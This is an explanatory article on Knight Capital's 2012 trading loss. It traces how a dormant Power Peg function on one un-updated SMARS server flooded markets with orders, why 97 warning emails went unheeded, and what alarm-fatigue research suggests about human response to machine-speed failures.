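# Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss and the limits of human response to a machine-speed failure

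## What did Knight's trading system do, and what went wrong in it?

Knight Capital Group, a financial services firm based in Jersey City, New Jersey, was one of the largest traders of shares in the United States in 2012. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its computer systems began sending the stock exchanges orders that no customer had placed and nobody at the firm intended. Knight's staff saw signs of trouble as soon as the market opened but took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. The resulting trades cost Knight more than $460 million, and within a week the firm had to sell most of itself to outside investors to stay in business. The episode is a useful case for studying how much a human supervisor can do about a failure that runs at machine speed.

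*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is by far the most detailed public account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, brought the case under a rule on how brokers control their access to those markets. Knight cooperated with the investigators, and its brokerage subsidiary settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The remaining details come from journalists, Knight's own filings and people who heard the story from insiders, and these sources disagree with the SEC on some points.

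### A market maker and its software

Knight was mainly a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and fills other brokers' customer orders. A market maker quotes one price at which it will buy a stock and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and it earns the difference. Buying 100 shares at $20.00 and selling them a moment later at $20.01 earns one dollar, so the business is profitable only at great volume.

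Much of Knight's volume began with ordinary investors, who mostly had no idea that Knight was involved. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes*, almost none of individual investors' orders still reached an exchange. Their brokers sent the orders to Knight or to a competitor such as Citadel, Citigroup or UBS. Knight paid the brokers for these orders and guaranteed the investors a slightly better price than the exchange would have given them. The SEC put Knight's share at approximately ten percent of all trading in US-listed shares throughout 2011 and 2012, counting trades for itself and for its customers. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the SEC, shows that market making brought in $704.5 million of the firm's $1.4 billion in revenue in 2011. Market making earned $256.1 million before tax, more than the $187.1 million earned by the firm as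 a whole, because other parts of the firm lost money.

Software did most of this work. Knight wrote in the same report that it conducted the "vast majority" of its market making with its own capital through automated quantitative models, which calculate prices and trade on them without anyone approving each trade. Employees whom Knight called cash traders handled very large orders, unusual order types and stocks affected by breaking news. Managers set position limits for some of the trading groups, and staff watched a screen that showed what the firm had bought and sold. Programmers and technicians decided what the software would do and which machines would run it, days or years before any particular trade, and the errors that led to 1 August were all made in this part of the work.

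In the study of automation, a human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. A cash trader working through an oversized order was close to being in the loop. The staff who supervised the automated trading were on the loop, and what a person in that position can do depends heavily on the means of intervening. The bluntest of these is a kill switch, which stops a system's trading at once, without anyone first having to find the fault. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) described it as what a firm can typically use when its computerised trading goes wrong.

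A firm has a long position in shares it owns and a short position in shares it has sold but does not own, which it owes to the buyer. Its net position is the value of its long positions minus the value of its short positions, and its gross position is the sum of the two. A firm that is long $3 million of one stock and short $2 million of another has a net position of $1 million and a gross position of $5 million. The gross position is often the better measure of risk, because the firm can lose on both stocks if the first falls and the second rises.

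### SMARS, the order router

The system that failed was SMARS, Knight's automated order router. The name stands for Smart Market Access Routing System, according to a case study by Henrico Dolfing (2019). SMARS received orders from other components of Knight's platform and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues, but it did not choose which shares to trade.

The order a customer sends is called a parent order. A venue may not have enough shares available at a good price to fill it all at once, so SMARS could split it into smaller child orders and send them one after another or to different venues. Each completed trade that came back was called an execution. SMARS ran on eight servers, and the SEC estimated that it generally accounted for one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. On those figures, roughly a tenth of Knight's trading passed through SMARS, the component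 that broke.

The day after the loss, Thomas Joyce, Knight's chairman and chief executive, told Bloomberg Television that the trouble was "more of a networking problem" than one of quantitative trading, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. He was right in the sense that no trading strategy had misjudged the market. But the router's place in the chain made a fault there worse than a fault further back. The SEC found that several of Knight's earlier systems, including the customer interface and the order management system, had controls against erroneous orders. SMARS, the router, was the last stage before the market, and Knight had no adequate control there. Nothing compared the orders that left SMARS with the orders that had entered it.

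### The New York Stock Exchange's new programme

Knight was changing SMARS in the summer of 2012 because the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start its Retail Liquidity Program. "Retail" means orders from individual investors, and "liquidity" means the supply of shares people are ready to trade at a given price. According to Fortune, about a third of all trades in NYSE-listed shares took place away from the exchange by then, and the exchange wanted some of the retail orders back from firms like Knight.

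The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE Amex LLC* (2012) approved the Program as a one-year pilot and describes how it worked. Exchange members could post hidden orders at prices at least a tenth of a cent better than the best public quote. When a stock had such an order, the exchange published the stock's name and whether the order was to buy or sell, but not its price or size. A broker could then send in a retail order to trade against the hidden one, provided the retail order came from a natural person and not a trading algorithm. If the best public offer is $20.01 and a hidden sell order is waiting at $20.009, an investor who buys 500 shares through the Program saves 50 cents.

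Knight competed with the Program for these orders, but its broker customers might want to use the Program, so Knight wrote new code that would let SMARS handle those orders. It had little time, because the SEC approved the Program on 3 July and the launch date was 1 August. Fortune's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012) counted 35 changes that the NYSE had made to its trading arrangements that year, each of which gave firms a reason to update their systems and procedures, and three more rule changes came out on the day of the launch. Dolfing calls the thirty-day schedule reckless.

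It is hard to judge how much the rush contributed. NYSE's *Technical Changes in Support of Retail Order Program* (2012), a notice to member firms dated 17 July, listed the new codes that firms had to put in their order messages and referred them to technical specifications dated 26 January. Firms could therefore have seen the message formats about six months before the launch. The SEC did not record when Knight's programmers started work, and it did not name haste as a cause. On the present evidence, time pressure is only a plausible part of the background.

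### Power Peg and the reused flag

SMARS had to distinguish parent orders for the new Program from all others. Knight's programmers did this with a flag, a field in the order message that switches on a particular piece of code when set to "yes". They reused an old flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg.

Power Peg was an order-handling function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its SMARS servers, where it could still run if called. According to the SEC, Knight planned to replace it with the new retail code in July 2012, after which a "yes" in the flag would start the retail code. The plan depended on deleting Power Peg from every server, because the same "yes" would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

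Power Peg's original purpose is less certain than many retellings suggest. Henrico Dolfing describes it as a test program that bought high and sold low to move prices in a controlled environment, but the SEC made no such finding. In August 2012, the market data firm Nanex guessed from the pattern of trades that Knight had released its test software by accident, the International Business Times reported. The later account of Power Peg as a test program may well come from that guess.

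*The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account pieced together from public sources and insiders, gives a different explanation, which its writer describes as second- or third-hand. It describes Power Peg as an order type for people making markets by hand. The order stayed open at a fixed price, SMARS renewed it at that price whenever somebody traded against it, and it cancelled itself when the total number of shares reached a very large ceiling. According to the account, the flag was reused because the message format had no room for new ones. All this is unconfirmed, and the writer puts the number of SMARS machines at ten, where the SEC counted eight. Still, an order type that renews itself until a counter stops it fits the SEC's description of the code better than a test program does.

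When Knight still used Power Peg, code that the SEC calls the cumulative quantity function counted how many shares of a parent order had already traded. Once the count reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved this function to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. The move disconnected the function from Power Peg, which, if called, would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled. Knight had not used Power Peg for two years and did not retest it. The defect stayed on Knight's servers for seven years and did no harm, because nothing called the code.

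### The missed server

Knight began installing the new retail code on Friday 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days. One of Knight's technicians did not copy it to one of the eight servers, which kept the old code, Power Peg. Installing in stages ordinarily guards against a fault in new code, because the fault shows up on a few machines before it reaches the rest, but here the fault was in the old code.

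Nobody noticed the missed server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check, although other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code. The SEC concluded that requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the mistake and prevented the events of 1 August.

Accounts of the installation differ. In a quarterly filing of 9 August 2012, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight linked the erroneous orders to trading software that it had installed "that day". Knight may only have meant that the software went into use on 1 August. The SEC's dates are more reliable because they come from an investigation that ended fourteen months later. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the technician ran a script that was supposed to update every machine, but it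 skipped one that was down for maintenance and reported success, and that machine returned to service with the old software. This is possible, since the SEC did not explain how the omission came about. If it is true, the technician had more reason to think the job was done than the phrase "did not copy" implies.

None of these steps would have caused much trouble alone. A server that lacked the retail code and had no use for the flag would probably have mishandled some of the new Program's orders in a small way. An old function that started by mistake but still had its share counter should have filled each order and stopped. These inferences follow from the SEC's findings about how the code worked, but no outsider has been able to run the software. The accident required the old code, a flag that pointed to it and a missing counter, all on the same machine. Knight made the decisions that led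 to this in 2003, 2005 and 2012.

### One order on two servers

For example, SMARS might receive a customer's order to buy 500 shares, with the flag set to "yes", and send it to the market in child orders of 100 shares each. These numbers are invented, but 100 shares is close to the average size of Knight's actual trades that morning.

Suppose first that the order goes to one of the seven servers with the new code. The flag starts the retail code. The server sends a child order for 100 shares, a seller at some venue fills it, and SMARS records that 100 of the 500 shares are filled. Four more child orders complete the parent order, and the server stops sending. The SEC did not describe the retail code line by line, but it found that these seven servers processed their orders correctly, and a router has to do something like this to process an order correctly.

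When the same order goes to the eighth server, the flag starts Power Peg. The server sends five child orders and gets five executions, as before, which fills the customer's order for 500 shares. One part of Knight's order handling system recorded that the parent order was complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS, and the counter that once stopped Power Peg was no longer connected to it. The server therefore keeps sending child orders in rapid sequence. After a thousand executions, it has bought 100,000 shares. The customer receives 500, and Knight owns the other 99,500 and must pay for them.

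The reverse happens with a customer's order to sell. The server sells the customer's 500 shares and then keeps selling shares that Knight does not have, so Knight ends up with a short position and owes those shares to the buyers.

Each child order in this sequence looked normal on its own. It was for a modest quantity of a listed stock, and it came from a broker entitled to send it. The mistake was that there were too many orders, which a person or a program could detect only by adding them up and comparing the total with the original 500. The server would keep sending child orders until somebody stopped it or disconnected it from the market.

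Knight Capital Group (2012) announced on 2 August that the erroneous orders had not negatively affected its clients. This is believable, at least for the clients' own orders, because the surplus trades were Knight's own. The SEC noted that some other people trading the same stocks that morning got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

### The result in figures

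The SEC traced the whole event to 212 parent orders, all of them small retail orders. They had reached Knight before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., and the firm intended them for the auction that sets each stock's opening price. From these, SMARS sent millions of child orders over about 45 minutes. At first the eighth server was the only source, and an attempted repair later spread the fault to the other seven. The child orders produced more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. (In the press release on the settlement, the SEC (2013) wrote of more than 4 million orders. The settled order itself gives that number for executions, which is a different quantity, as an order need not result in a trade.)

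Each parent order led on average to nearly 19,000 executions totaling close to 1.9 million shares, and Knight completed about 1,500 trades a second. In August 2012, Bloomberg News reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the dormant software multiplied trades by one thousand. The sources were right about the dormant software, but a fixed multiple does not fit the SEC's explanation, in which the number of surplus trades depended only on how long the fault ran and how fast the venues filled the orders.

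The same explanation may account for the pattern that led Nanex to suspect a test program. In the shares of Exelon, a power company, Nanex saw somebody buy at the higher of the two quoted prices and sell at the lower one almost immediately afterwards, about 40 times a second. Two customer orders, one to buy Exelon and one to sell it, would produce this if both landed on the faulty server and neither ever finished. The SEC did not publish the 212 orders, but they covered only 154 stocks, so some stocks had more than one order, and a test program isn't needed to explain the pattern.

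Knight's trades were large enough to move prices. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than five percent. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent and Knight accounted for more than half the volume.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its gross position was therefore about $6.65 billion, although the long positions exceeded the short ones by only about $350 million. A month earlier, on 30 June 2012, the Knight shares held by outside investors were worth $838.8 million, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K* for that year.

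## Why did 97 warning emails alert no one?

An internal system at Knight began sending emails about the fault at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012. A group of employees had received 97 of them by 9:30, when the market opened and the losses began. The SEC, which calls the messages "BNET rejects", found that nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

### The timing of the emails

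Retellings often treat the emails and the losses as simultaneous. PagerDuty's *Don't Lose $460 Million Dollars From a Software Glitch*, a blog post from a company that sells alerting software, puts the 97 emails next to the 45 minutes of trading and concludes that Knight's staff "responded too late". A reader could easily picture people ignoring an email every 28 seconds as the losses grew, although the post later quotes the SEC's paragraph with the correct times. The 97 emails went out between 8:01 and 9:30, an average of one every 55 seconds. The SEC did not publish the times of individual messages or state whether more followed after 9:30.

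The timing of the emails rules out machine speed as the reason staff missed the warning. After 9:30, Knight was completing about 1,500 trades a second, and every minute staff spent thinking cost money. The SEC's findings show no unwanted trades from the fault before then, and staff had about twice as long to respond as the later crisis lasted.

SMARS, Knight's order router, set off the emails as it processed retail orders for trading before the official opening, not the 212 customer orders that later caused the losses. The SEC traced the emails to the same missed server, but it did not explain why the early orders produced an error message while the 212 produced millions of trades. Perhaps a check in the old code prevented Power Peg from running outside normal trading hours, but this is a guess that only Knight's programmers could confirm.

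The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages to be system alerts, and that its staff generally did not review them on receipt. The word "generally" suggests that BNET rejects were familiar to staff from other days. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client summary *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, wrote that nobody took action because the emails were not designed as alerts. That explanation is likely to be right, but it is an inference, since the SEC stated the two facts without saying that one caused the other.

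### "Power Peg disabled"

Each email referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Somebody who knew the background could almost have diagnosed the problem from this, because Knight had meant to delete Power Peg from all eight servers, and only a server that still had the old code could produce an error about it.

The same words could have reassured someone without the background, though this is inference, because the SEC took no view on how the recipients would have understood them. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, and a retired function should be "disabled". An employee who vaguely remembered Power Peg might have concluded that a stray order had called it and that the system had correctly rejected the order. The word was also wrong on the most important point, because Power Peg started running at 9:30. Nothing in the SEC's description suggests that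 the emails included the alarming facts, which were that the new retail orders carried Power Peg's old flag and that the code behind the flag had lost its share counter.

The programmers who had chosen to reuse the flag were best placed to see the significance of the emails. The SEC did not state whether any of these programmers received them.

The staff responsible for the launch may have had some reason for confidence while the emails were arriving. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives an unconfirmed account in which Knight ran the new software for three days before the launch and tested some retail orders on one of the live servers. The test succeeded because that server happened to have the new code. In the same account, the retail orders that began arriving at 8:01 also appeared to go well.

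### The screen that people did watch

Knight's primary tool for monitoring risk was PMON, a screen that showed the positions the firm held from trades already made. When the market opened, senior employees looked at it and saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, the internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. They therefore noticed the problem almost at once, but PMON did little to help them judge how serious it was.

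The SEC found that PMON relied entirely on human monitoring and generated no automated alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not display the limits for accounts or trading groups, so the person monitoring it had to know a limit by heart to recognise that a position had passed it. PMON also fell behind and produced inaccurate reports during heavy trading, as it did on 1 August.

Knight had given the 33 Account a gross position limit of $2 million. When the orders stopped, the firm's gross position was about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the unwanted trades would have passed $2 million in under a second, or in about eight seconds at a tenth of that pace. A program that compared the position with the limit could have caught the breach as it happened, which no person watching a delayed screen could have done. Knight had not built that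 comparison into PMON.

The missing limit probably mattered less for noticing the problem than for deciding what to do about it. This too is inference, but senior staff could see without a displayed limit that the positions were unusually large. A $2 million limit, displayed next to a position many times that size, would have shown that the firm was breaking its own rules. Without it, the people at the screen had to judge whether the morning was unusual enough to stop trading.

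At 9:30, the emails that pointed to the right router and function were in inboxes where nobody was looking for them. Senior people were instead watching PMON, which showed only the consequences of the fault, in an account that mixed positions from several sources. According to the SEC, Knight's reliance on tools like PMON contributed to its failure to promptly detect how severe the problem was.

### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

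Whether loud alarms for the BNET rejects would have helped Knight depends on how often they would have been false. The chance that an alarm is real follows from three quantities: the hit rate H, the share of real faults that set off the alarm; the false-alarm rate F, the share of healthy cases that set it off; and the base rate p, the share of all cases that involve a real fault.

P(real fault, given an alarm) = (H × p) ÷ (H × p + F × (1 − p))

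Suppose an alarm catches 95 percent of real faults and goes off wrongly in 5 percent of healthy cases, and one case in 200 is a real fault. In 20,000 cases, the alarm will sound for 95 of the 100 real faults and 995 of the 19,900 healthy cases. Only about 9 percent of those 1,090 alarms are real, so a person who dismissed every one would be right about 91 percent of the time.

Better detection hardly helps, because even if the alarm caught every fault, the share of alarms that are real would still be only about 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to half a percent would raise that share to about 49 percent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on computer security teams, credits the researcher Axelsson with formalising this point for security alarms. Two decades later, the survey describes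 it as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many false alarms tend to miss the real ones.

Two independent alarms of the kind in the example would raise the chance of a real fault from 9 percent to about 64 percent, but the 97 emails all had the same cause. A harmless misconfiguration would also trigger an email every time the same kind of order came through, so a 97th identical email adds very little to the second. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the SEC's order, the engineer John Allspaw asked whether the passage about the emails would read differently if there had been one message, or 10,000.

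The figures above are invented to show the arithmetic. Knight's false-alarm rate for the BNET rejects is unknown outside the firm, because the SEC did not publish how many of them Knight's systems sent on an ordinary day or how many of those concerned anything serious.

### How people treat frequent alarms

Hospitals have some of the best measurements of how people respond to alarms, because their monitors log every alarm and observers can see who responds. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected two months of alarm records from three Swedish emergency departments and interviewed 20 staff members. The monitors raised 396,011 alarms, averaging one every 30 seconds in the two larger departments and one every two minutes in the smallest. The BNET rejects, at one every 55 seconds, fall within that range. About 85 percent of the hospital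 alarms were technical, triggered by problems such as a loose electrode rather than by the patient's condition.

The staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones after a median of 132 seconds, but a quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for almost 15 minutes or longer. By the study's estimates, an extra 100 alarms an hour would slow the median response by less than a second for severe alarms and by about 20 seconds for the others. The severe alarms had their own sound, and somebody had to go to the bedside to confirm them, whereas the less severe ones stopped on their own if the patient's readings returned to normal. This design may explain part of the difference in response times, though staff also knew which alarms meant danger. The researchers could not determine how many alarms were false or whether the delays harmed anyone.

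They also found that no one was assigned to watch the central monitors. Almost every interviewee regarded the alarms as the whole team's responsibility. One physician with ten years' experience said an alarm could keep sounding while the nurse was away because the assistant nurse and the doctor each assumed it was someone else's problem. People who receive an automated group email may reason the same way, although none of Knight's recipients has publicly said what they thought.

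Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, tested whether giving nurses more control over alarms would reduce alarm fatigue. Pairs of nursing students watched two intensive care units in an Israeli hospital during 43 half-hour sessions, some before and some after the hospital let nurses set the alarm thresholds. The staff did not know the study was about alarms. Any visible reaction, even a glance towards the monitor, counted as a response. Before the change, staff in each unit did not respond to about a third of the monitor alarms that qualified for a response. Afterwards, the response rate in the children's unit went from 65 to 69 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. For the adult unit, the paper's abstract gives an unchanged 50 percent, but its detailed results show a fall from 64 to 45 percent. Nurses reported more confidence,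 but the observers recorded no clear gain in attention, so control over alarms may not be enough to restore trust in them.

It is harder to observe why people stop reacting. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* argues that the most dangerous form of alarm fatigue is "conditioned inattention", in which staff who have heard thousands of harmless alarms come to assume, without deciding to, that the next one is harmless too. An experiment described in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) fits this explanation. Dutt and colleagues trained two groups to judge simulated security alarms. Real threats made up 52 percent of one group's training alarms and 12 percent of the other's. Both groups then judged a set in which 32 percent were real. The group that had trained with fewer real threats caught fewer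 of them and raised more false alarms.

Teams that watch computer systems face far more alerts than nurses do. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected the network alerts of a working security operations centre, the office where analysts look for signs of cyberattack. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which summarises their results, the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. A reader at Knight could have put "Power Peg disabled" in this class, as an accurate message about something harmless.

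Software operations, the work of keeping a company's own programs running, is the closest of these fields to what Knight's technicians did. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large, unnamed internet company. More than 70 percent of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Some produced tens of thousands a day without a single failure, often because an engineer had set a threshold too low or a machine restarted on schedule every night. The company tended to treat existing alert rules as valid indefinitely.

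None of these studies involved a trading firm, and Knight's emails were far fewer than the alerts at the internet company. The studies make it unsurprising that people at Knight ignored a recurring automated message, but they cannot establish that alarm fatigue was the reason. The staff may never have thought of the messages as alarms.

### What an alert needs

A message works as an alert when it interrupts a specific person who understands it and knows what to do next, and when it is right often enough to be worth the interruption. Neither of Knight's channels came close to meeting these conditions.

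| Requirement | BNET rejects | PMON |
|---|---|---|
| A channel that interrupts | No: ordinary email | No: somebody had to be looking at the screen |
| A named owner | None known; the emails went to a group | Senior staff watched it, but no procedure assigned them a response |
| A clear meaning | Right router and function, in wording that could mislead | Positions without limits or causes, and late in heavy trading |
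| A prescribed action | None known | None |
| A tolerable false-alarm rate | Unknown | Not applicable, as it raised no alarms |

Of the requirements for an alarm, the prescribed action is the one designers most easily leave out. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, an international standard for medical equipment counts an alarm as actionable if it calls for an intervention within a set time, which depends on the alarm's priority. By that measure, fewer than 23 percent of alarms in intensive care are actionable. "Power Peg disabled" had no priority and no time limit. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that anyone at Knight had decided in advance what a recipient should do about it, or by when.

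Yu and colleagues found that individual alerts flagged abnormal behavior without the context engineers needed to understand it, so the engineers had to work out what had happened from system documents and old incident reports. Their tool uses a language model to briefly summarize the likely cause and recommend a response. One added sentence would have given Knight's emails enough context, saying that no server with the new code should be able to produce this error and that any server producing it on launch day should not be trading.

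A tolerable rate of false alarms is the hardest requirement to meet, because making alarms less sensitive also means missing real faults. One way round this is to rank alarms, so people spend their limited time on the most suspicious ones. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tests several simple signals on eight sets of security alerts, drawn from one company network and four test environments. The signals included an alert's severity label, the number and variety of alerts on the same machine within a short time, and how rare that kind of alert was. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Severity labels alone scored 0.72 on average, and a weighted combination of all the signals scored 0.92. The study measured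 rankings and not the behaviour of analysts, so the benefit to human attention is still a projection.

This method would probably have moved Knight's emails up the list. They had no severity label, since Knight did not treat them as alerts, but 97 messages from one router in 89 minutes is a lot, and the error text was probably rare. Knight is not known to have used the flag between 2003 and 1 August 2012, so other BNET rejects may have been routine while one that mentioned Power Peg was new that morning. If so, a rule that picked out new error messages would have caught the Power Peg message at 8:01.

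### Could the emails have prevented the loss?

The SEC said that a procedure for integrating the BNET rejects into Knight's monitoring "could have prevented the events of August 1". It faulted the firm for lacking such a procedure and did not find that any recipient had been careless. The order describes the emails as "a potential opportunity" to find and fix the fault before the market opened. The SEC's press release dropped the word "potential", and many retellings have since left out the rest of the order's caution.

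There is much to support the SEC's view. Anyone who took the message seriously needed only to compare the software on the eight servers, find the one that differed, and either update it or take it out of service. Technicians do this routinely, and 89 minutes should have been enough.

Allspaw questioned whether anyone had reason to start investigating. The SEC's order does not cover whether Knight's systems had sent such emails before, whether the recipients trusted them, why they went by email instead of a channel that demands an immediate answer, or whether they contained enough for an engineer to act on. He remarked that every outage, in hindsight, had warning signs that people missed. This is a fair objection to blaming the recipients, since the emails look clearer now than they can have looked then. It has less force against the SEC's narrower claim, because a procedure spares people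 from having to guess which messages to trust. Knight's records of earlier BNET rejects would largely settle the matter. If messages about Power Peg had been arriving for years, ignoring them was reasonable, but if the first one came on the morning the new program launched, Knight was missing a very simple check.

Even someone who read the emails carefully could have made things worse. An error on the first morning of a new program is easily blamed on the new software, and the obvious remedy is to remove it. Knight's staff did that later in the morning. If they had done it at 8:30, all eight servers would have had the old code when the market opened.

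The safest instruction would therefore have been one that required no diagnosis, such as keeping the new program's orders out of SMARS until somebody had explained the error. Knight would have lost some retail business on launch day, and the loss would have been unnecessary whenever the warning was false. Whether the firm could have tolerated such losses depends on how often the BNET reject warnings were false, and nobody has published that figure.

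## Why could the staff not find the fault while it was running?

Trouble was visible inside and outside Knight almost as soon as the market opened at 9:30. Staff took much longer to find the system responsible, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. The SEC's order describes what they did in the 45 minutes after the open but gives hardly any clock times. The times come from newspapers, a market data firm and later retellings, several of which rely on unnamed sources.

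### The first five minutes

The SEC found that senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, an outside market data firm, was quoted by the journalist Pam Martens (2012) as saying that the firm's monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks as soon as trading began. Several stocks traded at a sustained rate of more than 100 trades a second.

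According to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, a press report from the same week, NYSE officials noticed an enormous spike in volume shortly after the opening bell and contacted the SEC. A regulator in the SEC's market watch room sent regular alerts to senior SEC officials. Within minutes, the authorities had traced the problem to Knight.

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared the exchange's volume that morning with its average over the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above the average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third, although the exchange counted irregular trading in only about 140 of its stocks. The first figure is probably small because the opening is busy on any day, so even many extra trades raise the percentage only slightly.

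Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported a call from the trading floor at about 9:35. Floor officials wanted to know what was causing unusual price swings in dozens of stocks. Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to locate the problem in the firm's systems, and the exchange had to call several times. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that some Knight employees had also seen the erratic orders and were sending alarmed messages to their managers.

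By about 9:35, people at Knight could see the positions on their own screen and had received messages from colleagues and a phone call from the exchange. They knew that something was badly wrong and that the problem was at Knight, but none of this information identified the system at fault.

### From 9:35 to 10:15

The evidence for the next 40 minutes is thinner. Nanex saw trading drop suddenly at 9:48 and 9:52, and guessed that Knight was restarting its system at those moments, in an analysis reprinted by the pseudonymous blogger Tyler Durden. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that volume peaked at 9:58, at about six times the average, then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. Pisani (2012), in *The Knight Fiasco*, put trading on the NYSE floor at about 300 million shares shortly after 10:00, well over twice the normal volume for that time of day.

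Citing the Wall Street Journal, the public radio station KALW (2012) reported that day that Knight had told its clients to send their orders elsewhere, but it did not say when. The instruction would have reduced the number of new customer orders that could set off the fault. It could not have stopped the orders already running, because Power Peg no longer checked whether the customer's order was complete.

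Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, was at home recovering from a knee operation. In *Lifetime Achievement* (Flanagan, 2014), he recalled that a colleague called with the news and that his wife then drove him to the office.

Sources disagree about when the episode ended. The SEC said it lasted approximately 45 minutes, Flanagan wrote that it lasted 30, and Nanex believed that someone found and stopped the faulty program just before 10:00. HuffPost's *The Meltdown of Knight Capital*, a review of Edgar Perez's book *Knightmare on Wall Street*, reports that Knight's technicians stopped the program by 10:00 but that it went on completing trades for another 15 minutes, which could reconcile these accounts. Perez had no access to Knight's management, so his version is weak evidence by itself. The volume figures fit it, but they would fit equally well if somebody had closed off the routes to the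 market one at a time.

| Time (a.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Senior staff at Knight see positions building in the 33 Account | SEC |
| 9:30 | Nanex's alarms go off on hundreds of stocks | Martens, quoting Nanex |
| First minute | NYSE volume is 12 percent above average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| Third minute | NYSE volume is 116 percent above average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
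| About 9:35 | The exchange calls Knight, and calls several times in all | Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot |
| 9:48 and 9:52 | Trading drops suddenly, then resumes | Nanex, reprinted by Durden |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks at about six times average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| About 10:15 | The unwanted orders have stopped | SEC |
| Time unknown | Knight removes the new code from seven servers | SEC |

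### Who stopped the orders?

The SEC's phrase "by the time that Knight stopped sending the orders" suggests that Knight ended the episode itself. But according to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, the exchange shut down Knight's trading about 45 minutes after the opening. The Wall Street Journal's sources also said that the exchange called Knight several times "before deciding to shut the firm off".

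Other accounts agree with the SEC's wording. *Too Fast to Fail* (2015) reports that Knight's own staff found and neutralised the code. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, whose account is unconfirmed, reports that the firm decided at 10:15 to shut down trading for the day and did so with a kill switch.

The SEC's phrase is weak evidence of who gave the command, because it comes from a sentence about the size of the positions. Both versions could also be true. SMARS was sending child orders to several trading centres, and an exchange can cut a broker off only from its own markets. If the NYSE did act, somebody at Knight or at the other venues still had to stop the remaining orders.

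The exchange's safeguards partly explain why it hesitated. Most of its measures against erratic trading depended on large moves in a stock's price, according to *Trying to Be Nimble, Knight Capital Stumbles*, but the first sign of Knight's fault was volume. The automatic halts for single stocks did not operate during the first 15 minutes of the day. It is therefore understandable that officials turned to the telephone. The press reports do not explain why the exchange could shut Knight off at 10:15 but not at 9:50.

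### Trades that had lost their origin

The problem first appeared in the 33 Account, but it was hard to trace from there. When an execution came back from the market, Knight's systems tried to match it to the unfilled part of a parent order. In the earlier example, the customer wanted 500 shares, so the first five executions of 100 shares matched the order. The order then had no unfilled shares left, so the systems put the sixth trade and every later one in the 33 Account.

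The account therefore collected the surplus trades, as Knight had designed it to do. But it also held positions that had arrived for other reasons, and the SEC found that staff could not quickly determine the nature or source of what was accumulating there. Trades in the account were by definition no longer linked to customer orders, and that link was the useful clue, because the orders behind the surplus trades all carried the flag for the new retail program. Judging from the SEC's description of the fault, anyone who compared the affected stocks with the morning's flagged orders should have found a flagged order for every affected stock. Whether anyone at Knight could have listed the flagged orders quickly is unknown.

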